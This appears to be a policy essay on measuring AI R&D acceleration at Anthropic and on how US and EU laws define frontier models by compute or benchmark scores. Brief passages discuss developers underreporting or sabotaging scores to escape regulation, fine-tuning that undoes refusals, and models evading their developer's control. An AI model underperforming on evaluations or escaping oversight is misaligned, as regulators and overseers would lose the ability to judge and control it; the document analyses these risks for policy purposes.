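An analyst estimates the change by plotting models' scores against their dates, fitting one line to the earlier period and another to the later one, and dividing the second slope by the first. If a company's models used to gain 14 points a year and now gain 27, progress is about 1.9 times as fast. This assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. If points became easier to gain near the top, the slope would rise even if progress had not accelerated.

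METR used this method when it studied Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The threshold of 2 is well inside both ranges.

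When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The result also depends on which models the analyst can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier. A later card, for a Haiku model, put it at about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. He writes that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. An outsider who tests only released models would therefore struggle to detect that the company was close to its threshold.

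A change in the rate of progress also takes time to detect. If the old rate is 14 points a year, 1.5 times that rate is 21 points a year and twice that rate is 28. Scores at the two faster rates would differ by less than two points after three months and by three and a half after six. That six-month difference is only slightly more than the full width of the 90% interval around a single model's score, such as the one Epoch AI gives for OpenAI's o3. The scores also lag behind current research, because the models being scored are the product of earlier research. If the rate of progress has doubled, models advance as much during a six-month wait as they used to in a year.

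A steeper line also doesn't show the cause, since more staff, more chips or closer tuning to the benchmarks would all steepen it. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

That guess matters because Anthropic's definition compares progress with both the fastest earlier rate and the rate expected without AI. Suppose the 1.9 estimate is right and AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9. Progress without AI would then have been about 1.18 times the old rate. The first ratio is 1.9, nearly a doubling, but the second is 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6, so Anthropic would fall short of the threshold. At 2.8, the top of METR's interval, the second ratio is just over 2 with the same 80% share, and both comparisons are satisfied.

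Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version, concluded instead that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She summarizes the definition as comparing current progress only with the fastest rate before AI contributed much, and her conclusion is easy to defend on that comparison. People with the same numbers could thus reach opposite conclusions because of one clause in the definition.

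### Just under two

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 14 August and covered the company's models as of 15 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), these included an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* puts Model 2's lead at 1.5 points on Anthropic's version of the index. At a rate of 14 points a year, that would be less than six weeks of progress.

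The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that models had by then saturated the clearest tests of research ability. Anthropic based its finding mostly on its estimate of the speed-up from AI. In the public version, it described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold, and acknowledged being less confident in this assessment.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

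METR was right about the wording. Readers who are told that a measurement is below the limit will assume there is some margin, but the estimate of 1.97 was only 0.03 below it and could easily have been wrong by several tenths. Anthropic had said in both the February and July versions of its policy that it might be sensible to add earlier thresholds that were easier to measure and carried lighter duties. If there had been one at, say, 1.5, the argument over 1.97 would have mattered much less, because some of the response would already have begun.

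In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

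METR had unusually good access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the study, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The policy did not require Anthropic to invite METR, because it requires outside review only for a model past the threshold or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. The Next Web reported in August that the Trust had not asked.

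The public saw much less of the evidence than METR did. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because publishing a way to speed up AI research would create the danger the threshold was meant to detect. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have ended the disagreement.

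### A determination in a share prospectus

While METR was finishing its study, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October and amended it several times. Zinner compared the passages about the threshold:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
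- On 2 November, it added that it had in the past missed such an acceleration until afterwards, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it announced that it had determined that it met the threshold, and dropped the sentence about current models.

Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also did not think the model was close to replacing its researchers.

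These statements are compatible because the definition lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it observes or expects, and a doubling is a change in pace across many models, which no single model has to show. Allowing for expectations also answers the main objection to using the slope, which is that it reveals acceleration too late. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators.

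The drawback is that outsiders can't check the finding. Anyone with access to a model can repeat a test on it, but a forecast about unreleased models depends on information that only the company has. METR said Anthropic's redactions had kept it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other material. Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

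The place of publication was also odd, because Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy doesn't require one. Anthropic only has to discuss whether it has crossed a threshold in its next Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. But companies that sell shares are legally liable for misleading investors about important facts, which may be why the news came out in November instead of months later.

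### What Anthropic had to do

The determination did not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. Its plan for this threshold consists mostly of work on security and oversight. Anthropic plans to:

- carry out ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers in the world
- log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or by AI systems
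- assess its models' behaviour and tendencies systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
- become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the participants in its public reward programmes together
- publish Risk Reports on these measures, with outside review.

Some of this was under way before the determination. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic reached the goal on finding ways round safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic's automated system had competed with the rewards programmes the company ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September. But Anthropic describes the Roadmap's goals as public goals on which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments.

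The duty to get an outside review is firmer. If a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reader needs to judge the risk, Anthropic must give at least one independent reviewer a version with almost no redactions. The reviewer can have no financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve the choice. Anthropic must also ask for public comments within 30 days.

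The November determination may not trigger this duty, though. The duty covers highly capable models, and a model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model crosses the research threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that it met the threshold through its expected progress, but that its newest released model did not. On a literal reading, the company could have met its threshold without having any model subject to the review duty. Anthropic could treat the determination as enough to trigger the duty, and its earlier invitation to METR suggests that it might, but the wording leaves that choice to the company.

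Anthropic's promises to delay development depend on its competitors and also use the term "highly capable". One of them covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so a forecast might be enough to trigger it. But without the required evidence about competitors, a pause remains optional, as Anthropic has made explicit since April.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, had objected to the February rewrite on these grounds, calling it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The November determination largely supports his objection. Under the 2024 policy, a finding that a model had crossed the threshold would have blocked its training or deployment until adequate safeguards were in place, whereas the 2026 finding mainly confirmed work the company already intended to do.

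Anthropic's defence is that a company that stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that appeal alongside METR's finding that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's appeal and its pace are consistent if pausing alone would achieve nothing, but the company has a strong commercial reason to believe this.

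Anthropic also deserves some credit for the finding itself. METR's interval would have allowed it to keep reporting a factor of less than two for months, and it could have used several clauses in the definition to avoid declaring the threshold met. It made the declaration anyway, during a share sale. In the same filing, it told investors that it was still evaluating the implications and would report further. Version 3.4 was still the policy in force on 2 December, and the next Risk Report is due by the middle of February 2027.

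## Which models the law covers: training compute and the attempts to use scores

Companies can choose which models their own safety policies cover, but a law also has to cover companies that would rather stay outside it, so its definition must be hard to dispute. The three US states with laws on frontier models all define these models by training compute, and the European Union's AI Act uses compute as a shortcut. Drafters in California and Washington tried to add test scores, but none of the three state definitions includes them. The EU still gives scores a role.

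### The enacted laws

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, compares this definition with others. New York's RAISE Act began with a similar threshold and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, and it also covered *distilled* models, which are smaller models that learn from a larger one's outputs. In March 2026, New York dropped the cost minimum and the distillation provision and adopted California's language. Illinois's SB 315 and the draft federal Great American AI Act use the same compute threshold, though the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the federal draft adds a revenue threshold for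 frontier developers.

*Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), explains that SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained such a model or begun to train one. A developer can therefore come under the law before it has a model to test. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a well-funded start-up with less revenue could train one of the world's largest models and still face only the lighter rules.

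According to a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, changes made to satisfy opponents narrowed SB 53 by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million. The changes also removed a provision letting the state's Attorney General adjust one of the definitions by regulation. SB 53 requires an annual reassessment of its definitions, but the Center for Data Innovation contrasts this with the EU, where the European Commission can change the threshold itself.

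The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10^25 operations, is ten times lower, but a developer can try to rebut the presumption.

No model had reached the training compute threshold of 10^26 when a US executive order first used the figure in 2023. xAI's Grok 3 became the first to pass it, in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI projections that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A definition based on this threshold may therefore cover many more models without any change to its wording.

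### SB 1047 and the words "in 2024"

California lawmakers saw early on that a compute threshold would become outdated. When SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, was introduced in February 2024, a model could fall under it because of its training compute or because it had "capability below the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but was "of otherwise similar general capability". *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, called the second condition "largely unintelligible" because the bill did not define the threshold, the benchmark or the similarity. ITIF was right that a developer could not have applied it. A charitable reading is that the drafters wanted to cover a model that did badly on one test but was otherwise as capable as the leading models.

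The clause was much clearer in the 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill covered a model if its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations. It also covered a model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The bill measured performance by "benchmarks commonly used to quantify the general performance" of the best foundation models, but it did not name the benchmarks or set a score.

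Earlier that month, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) noted in its analysis of the bill that the words "in 2024" had stayed in the first part of the definition by mistake, and that the bill's author had agreed to remove them. In the April text, the words no longer qualify the plain compute threshold, but they do qualify the performance clause, where they fix the standard at what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. Without them, a developer could argue for a comparison with what the same compute achieves today, and the standard would rise every time training methods improved.

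Suppose that each year, better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. By 2027, a developer could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using only 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth as many. SB 1047's performance clause would have covered the new model. SB 53 would not, even though the new model would be as capable as one that SB 1047 was meant to regulate.

The April text also used benchmarks to exempt models. Before training began, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" if the model would score lower than a comparison model on all the relevant benchmarks and would have no greater general capability. The comparison model had to be either one that the bill didn't cover and that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or one that already had an exemption. The developer had to certify the claim under penalty of perjury. A developer that made an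 honest mistake could stay within the law by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until the developer met the other requirements.

G42 has a similar company policy, under which it presumes that a model is safe if it scores below one that evaluators have cleared. But G42 tests a finished model, whereas a Californian developer would have had to forecast a model's score before training it. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a "perpetual catch-22", since a developer could not know whether a model qualified without training it first. That somewhat overstates the problem, because a developer could accept the full duties and train the model without the exemption. Even so, a score is of little use in a rule that takes effect before training.

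Industry groups also objected to the incentives. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained in *New state agency would be required to certify AI models* that the bill encouraged new companies "not to outperform old models". A performance threshold, if companies respond to it at all, gives them a reason to build a worse product or make a good one look worse, whereas a compute threshold gives them a reason to use less compute, which they would like to do anyway.

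The bill still contained the performance clause when the Senate passed it in May, by 32 votes to 1. By 5 June the clause was gone, and the Assembly version covered only models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, links the Assembly's repeated amendments to complaints that the bill would stifle innovation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) discussed the definition at length in its June analysis but did not mention the deleted clause, so it is unclear which objection was decisive. The committee did explain why it abolished the exemption. It agreed that assessing a model before it exists was confusing, and it saw little sense in excusing some models from a bill that treated every model above the compute threshold as risky.

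The cost condition reversed the effect of the clause it replaced, because a model used to fall under the bill if it met either of two conditions and now had to meet both. *Legal Considerations* points out that the bill went from guarding against missing efficient models in the May version to guarding against covering cheap ones in the final version. The change made no difference at first, since 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million in 2024. But suppose they cost $150 million and the price falls by 30% a year. After five years they would cost about $25 million, so a developer would need roughly 4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million, four times the original legal threshold, even though models with a given amount of training compute would have become more capable.

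The final bill let a state agency reset the compute threshold starting in 2027, but it fixed the $100 million cost threshold in statute, so only the legislature could change it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### The Center for AI Policy's 70% and 80%

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, included evaluation scores in its proposals. It launched in 2023 with a plan for a federal authority that would license frontier AI, and discussed the details with critics in the comments on its LessWrong announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*. A model would need a licence if it met any one of several criteria, including parameter count, training cost, amount of training data and a score of 70% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

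The Center chose 70% because Llama 2, the best model that anyone could then download, scored 68.9%. It saw little point in licensing weaker models, since people could use Llama 2 instead. It also conceded that probably no model at the time could cause a catastrophe. The 70% threshold therefore identified models that were better than the best free one, and it was likely to go out of date as soon as somebody released a better free model.

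Critics pointed out that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70% on MMLU. GPT-4 could reach 89% with careful prompting and corrections for errors in the exam. The Center had announced that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers, but one critic counted more than 3,000 models based on Llama 2 on a single website and warned that each might need government review. The data criterion of one trillion tokens would have covered most language models from the previous six months. The Center revised that criterion and reworded its claim about developers. METR's template for developers behind the frontier lists later MMLU scores of 85.7% for GPT-4o and 91.8% for OpenAI's o1, so a 70% threshold would soon have been far below the best models' scores.

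In April 2024 the Center published a complete draft law, announced in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* goes through the draft clause by clause. Models trained with less than 10^24 operations would count as "low-concern" and have no duties. Above that, a developer would have to register its plans and test the model every month during training. If the model scored 80% on any listed benchmark, the developer would have to stop training and report the result, and the model would become "high-concern" and need permits. A very large training run would also require a permit application. In *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1*, the Center wrote that Meta's model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, would have needed registration and basic benchmark tests, and that at 10^26 it would have needed a full application.

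This design handles the timing problem better than SB 1047's exemption did. A developer can calculate its compute in advance, so it knows whether it will have to test. Once there is a model to test, the score determines whether the heavier duties apply. The draft departed from this order by requiring developers to include the model's final benchmark scores in the plan they registered before training, which Mowshowitz understandably found strange.

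If reaching the threshold on any one of several tests triggers the rule, a developer can't stay below it as easily by neglecting a single subject, but false alarms become more likely. A harmless model with a 5% chance of reaching 80% on each of five unrelated tests would trigger the rule about 23% of the time, which is a high rate for a duty to stop training.

The draft made it a crime to intentionally sabotage a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny, punishable by six months to a year in prison. Mowshowitz thought this too light for what amounts to lying on an application. A longer prison term would not address the more likely problem of companies testing their models half-heartedly. Such a company hasn't sabotaged anything, and a prosecutor would have great difficulty proving what it intended.

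### Presumption and rebuttal in the EU

According to Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, the EU's AI Act gives providers of all general-purpose models basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation, and adds further duties for models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs to the second group if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators assess with suitable technical methods, "including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

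Under the first route, a model above the 10^25 threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities without anyone running a test, but a model below it can still qualify by either route. *Legal Considerations* describes the EU's compute threshold as sufficient but not necessary, whereas the 10^26 threshold that the US executive order used for reporting was both sufficient and necessary.

When the Commission makes its own decision about a model, it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. They include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, and the number of users. The Act sets no threshold score for any benchmark, so a score is one piece of evidence among several, much as it is for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. For example, the Commission could use the criteria to designate a distilled model that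 used little compute but performs nearly as well as the best models and has millions of users.

A provider (the Act's term for a developer that puts a model on the market) can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. Suppose Larkspur trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, but so inefficiently that it scores much worse than the leading models on every major benchmark. Larkspur could submit those results and ask to be released from the extra duties.

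A low score then gets the company an exemption, and the company itself supplies the evidence. A careful regulator would ask how Larkspur ran the tests, how many attempts the model had and whether it could use tools. Otherwise a provider might avoid the duties by reporting a plain first attempt, the kind on which Larkspur's model scored 67% instead of 73%. Providers have the same incentive when the Commission considers designating a smaller model, but then the Commission or its panel has started the inquiry and has a reason to look for stronger performance.

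Whether a rebuttal succeeds also depends on how capable other models are. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model that matched the leaders one year may be clearly inferior two years later. Meanwhile, more and more models pass the 10^25 threshold. If the threshold stays there, providers of a growing share of the models above it will have a good case for rebuttal, and the Commission will have to spend more time judging benchmark results. It can avoid some of this work by raising the threshold, since Article 51 allows it to amend the figure and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators" as algorithms and hardware improve.

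### What compute misses and what scores get wrong

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article on compute thresholds, lists revenue, number of users, types of use and number of parameters, alongside benchmarks and compute, as ways to select models for regulation. Compute has become the main criterion in enacted laws, largely for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an official can check it afterwards against records of chips and running time. Models also tend to become more capable as developers train them with more compute.

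People can still disagree about which operations to count. SB 53 counts the total, including fine-tuning and later modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). If Larkspur uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the first stage of training and 3 × 10^25 for later reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which puts the model over the threshold. The model would be below the threshold if the definition counted only the first stage.

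Distillation is harder to deal with. Suppose Larkspur uses its large model to train a small one with only 5 × 10^24 operations, and the small model keeps most of the large one's ability. Larkspur is still a covered developer because of the large model. But a rival that buys access to the large model and trains its own small model on the answers may never come near 10^26 operations, and so may not be covered. New York's original distillation clause targeted such small models, though its high cost threshold limited which developers it applied to. Since the March 2026 amendments, New York's law has had the same gap as California's.

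Training compute also doesn't account for the computing that reasoning models do while answering, which gives them much of their ability. A developer can let a model think ten times as long on each question without increasing its training compute. A benchmark score would reflect the improvement if the tester also let the model think that long.

Specialised models can also be dangerous at a much smaller size. The 2023 executive order therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general threshold. SB 53 has only the general threshold, so a protein-design model could fall well below it and still help someone make a weapon. A general benchmark index could miss that model too.

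A compute threshold can't catch small changes made to a model after training. Later versions of SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model once the fine-tuning had used 3 × 10^25 operations. The Assembly Committee compared this threshold with what was known about OpenAI's models. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI reported that 50 to 100 examples, at most about 200,000 tokens, were enough to begin changing a model's behaviour. GPT-4's training therefore used about 65 million times as many tokens. Changing a model's behaviour doesn't necessarily make it more capable, but it may be enough to undo the model's refusals.

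US export controls show how a hardware measure can become outdated. In the 1990s, the government restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined by how many million theoretical operations they could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. *Legal Considerations* recounts that the measure itself eventually became obsolete, which left the controls "ineffective at best" for several years.

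A score avoids many of these problems because it measures what the model can do, however the developer achieved it. But the score depends on how the model is tested. Two competent testers can honestly get different results from the same model, and METR got different results itself when it changed its testing software. A developer has good reason to prefer the lower score, and could get one by testing the model without a web browser, which is much easier than hiding a training run of 10^26 operations.

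A statute that uses scores may also leave unclear who has the legal authority to fill in its details. SB 1047's performance clause, for example, did not specify which benchmarks were relevant or how much compute would be enough in a given year. *Legal Considerations* examines what would happen if Congress passed a similar clause without naming an agency to decide these details. Until 2024, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so developers would now have a better chance of overturning an agency's numbers. Congress could prevent this by giving an agency explicit authority, but if it authorised only updates to the compute threshold, the agency might not be able to switch to another measure.

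On balance, compute is the better tool for deciding who must test a model and report on it, since these duties cost fairly little and have to begin early, but it is a poor way to tell which models are dangerous. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft and the EU's Act both use compute first and capability second. A high capability score adds duties under the draft, while a low one removes them under the Act. The definitions in the three state laws use compute but not capability.

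### A fixed line at 174, or one that moves

A legislature that did want to use a score would have to choose between a fixed threshold and one that moves with the best model. Suppose that in November 2026 one law covers every model scoring at least 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the record Claude Fable 5.2 had just set, and a second law covers every model within 7 points of the best score. Suppose also that the best score keeps rising by 14 points a year, so that 7 points is about six months of progress.

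| November | Best model | Fixed line | Furthest a covered model can be behind the best | Moving line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 174 | 174 | 0 points | 167 |
| 2027 | 188 | 174 | 14 points, or one year | 181 |
| 2028 | 202 | 174 | 28 points, or two years | 195 |
| 2029 | 216 | 174 | 42 points, or three years | 209 |

At first, the fixed threshold covers Fable 5.2 and perhaps GPT-6.2 Astra, which has about the same score. A developer six months behind the leaders comes under the law in May 2027, and one two years behind in November 2028. By late 2029, the law covers models 42 points behind the best. That is almost the gap between Fable 5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130), which hardly anyone in 2026 would call a frontier model.

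Under the moving line, the number of covered developers stays roughly constant if the field stays as spread out as it is now. But Fable 5.2 stops being covered in May 2027, when the best model passes 181, even though it can still do everything it could in November 2026. If it was dangerous enough to regulate then, it probably still is, unless people have used those six months to strengthen their defences.

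Whether a fixed or a moving threshold is better depends on the law's purpose. A fixed threshold suits a law about a particular danger, because what a weapon-maker can do with a model doesn't depend on whether a better one exists. Legislators who mainly want to watch for unfamiliar abilities, without burdening other developers, have more reason to choose a moving one. Critics of the Center for AI Policy's first proposal split in this way, though they all wanted to keep the law up to date. One wanted thresholds that rose with the best model's performance, set each year as a percentage of it, so that the law would cover only the frontier. Another suggested a compute threshold that fell every year, perhaps by half, because better methods would let developers reach a dangerous level with less compute.

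The Center for Data Innovation favours keeping the category of covered models small. It also wants Congress to have a federal standards body define the category by dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly. The Center does not say which aim should take priority if they conflict. If 200 models could all help somebody make a biological weapon, a definition based on that capability would have to include all of them.

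*Legal Considerations* discusses another definition that changes over time, based on what regulators know. US law on toxic substances treats a chemical as new if it isn't on an official list, and a new chemical needs a licence. By analogy, a law could cover AI models until regulators understand them. This would fit the concern about unfamiliar abilities better than any score, but regulators would need a procedure for deciding when they understand a model well enough, which might be harder to agree on than a test.

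If the law's threshold moves with the best score on Epoch AI's index, setting it as a percentage of that score makes no sense, because the index's zero point is arbitrary. The best model scores 174, so a 90% threshold would be 156.6, which is 17.4 points lower. If Epoch AI had placed the whole scale 100 points lower, the best model would score 74 and the threshold would be 66.6, only 7.4 points lower. The law would then cover different models although nothing about them had changed. Setting the threshold a fixed number of points below the best score avoids this problem.

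But a gap depends on two uncertain scores. The 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 extends about 1.6 points to either side. If two models had intervals of that size and independent errors, the gap between them would be uncertain by about 2.3 points either way, or two months of progress in a six-month window. The window also shrinks if progress speeds up. At 28 points a year, 7 points is three months of progress, so the law would stop covering models sooner, just when regulators had less time to study them.

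A developer can at least plan for a fixed threshold. If the threshold depends on rivals' scores, a developer may not know when it starts training what score will matter by the time it finishes. The law would also have to specify whether unreleased models count. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had an internal model more capable than any it had released. If such models count, one company's secret progress raises the threshold for everyone, and a competitor might fall outside the law without being able to find out why. If they don't count, the threshold stays lower and covers more models than the legislature intended, but everyone can see where it is.

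## Legal duties that depend on capability thresholds

A compute threshold determines only which developers a law covers. Under California's SB 53, many of a large developer's safety duties depend on a second threshold, the capability level at which a model could become dangerous, and the developer sets that threshold itself. The 2026 bills mostly keep this arrangement and add people to check the developer's work, or restrict something easier to measure than capability.

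### How a voluntary threshold becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish, implement and "comply with" a frontier AI framework, according to AGORA's copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". It must also describe the safeguards that follow from the result, and how the developer reviews the result and the safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally.

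The law's numerical thresholds measure harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. No test measures how many deaths a model would cause, so each developer has to decide for itself which capabilities would make such an incident possible.

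Suppose Larkspur has grown large enough for SB 53 to cover it, and its published framework still contains the 70% rule. A new model scores 73%, and Larkspur releases it the next day without the four weeks of outside testing. The state's Attorney General can now sue Larkspur for failing to comply with its own framework. Nobody else can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million for each one.

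That is a small sum for a company of this size. As a large developer, Larkspur has annual revenue above $500 million, which is at least $38 million every four weeks. If the delay would cost it more than 3% of that revenue, paying the maximum fine for one violation would be cheaper than waiting.

The Attorney General would also have to find out about the violation. When Larkspur releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although it has a defence if a statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It may not punish employees who work on these risks for telling the Attorney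 General about a violation. If Larkspur's summary left out the 73%, the state might learn of it only from one of those employees.

The thresholds were a late addition to the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version that called for information about developers' testing procedures and safeguards but did not mention capability thresholds. The committee's amendments added them to both the safety protocol and the report on each released model. Developers would have had to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold and document what they had done in response.

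The enacted law is looser because it keeps the thresholds in the framework but does not separately require developers to announce that a model has crossed one. The required summary of results might be too general to reveal a crossing, and developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In its September analysis, the same committee listed other concessions to the bill's opponents, which removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

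One change, however, made the bill stricter. The July text required developers to write, implement and publish their protocols. By September, the bill also required developers to comply with them, which makes a company's promises enforceable in court.

### What a company can still change

SB 53 sets no minimum for the thresholds or for the safeguards attached to them. A developer must review its framework at least once a year and can rewrite it at any time without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

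This lets Larkspur easily avoid crossing its threshold. If it expects a score of 73%, it could raise the threshold to 80% on 1 June, release the model on 2 June and publish the new framework on 1 July. The report it publishes at release would still have to summarise the assessment, so an attentive reader might notice a change, but the model would already be on sale. SB 53 likewise did not prevent xAI from dropping its ceilings on lying and restricted answers in June 2026.

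*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the law provides no way to verify that companies keep their commitments and no standard for judging whether those commitments are adequate. It also argues that a company could identify a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. The statute itself imposes no such duty, but it requires companies to follow their own frameworks. A company whose framework promises safeguards at that level of risk would therefore have to apply them, which leaves the gap widest for companies that promised the least.

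The main defence of SB 53 is that officials knew too little to write the thresholds themselves. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, says the law trusts AI companies to design their own practices because they hold much of the expertise. In the report's account, companies must also disclose the evidence so that the government can verify it and write better rules later. A legislature seems unlikely to have got the number right in 2025, given how often Anthropic had to reword a single threshold. But the law is weaker on verification, and the audits would have been a large part of that.

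New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's. New York's law differs most clearly in reporting and enforcement. In December 2025 the governor's office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and would face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Delaying a release would often cost Larkspur more than a $3 million fine.

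### Risk tiers and the safe reference model

The EU's code of practice also lets developers define their own thresholds, but it has stricter requirements for how they do so. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the current model's level. The signatory must explain why the risk would be acceptable, allow a safety margin, and not proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

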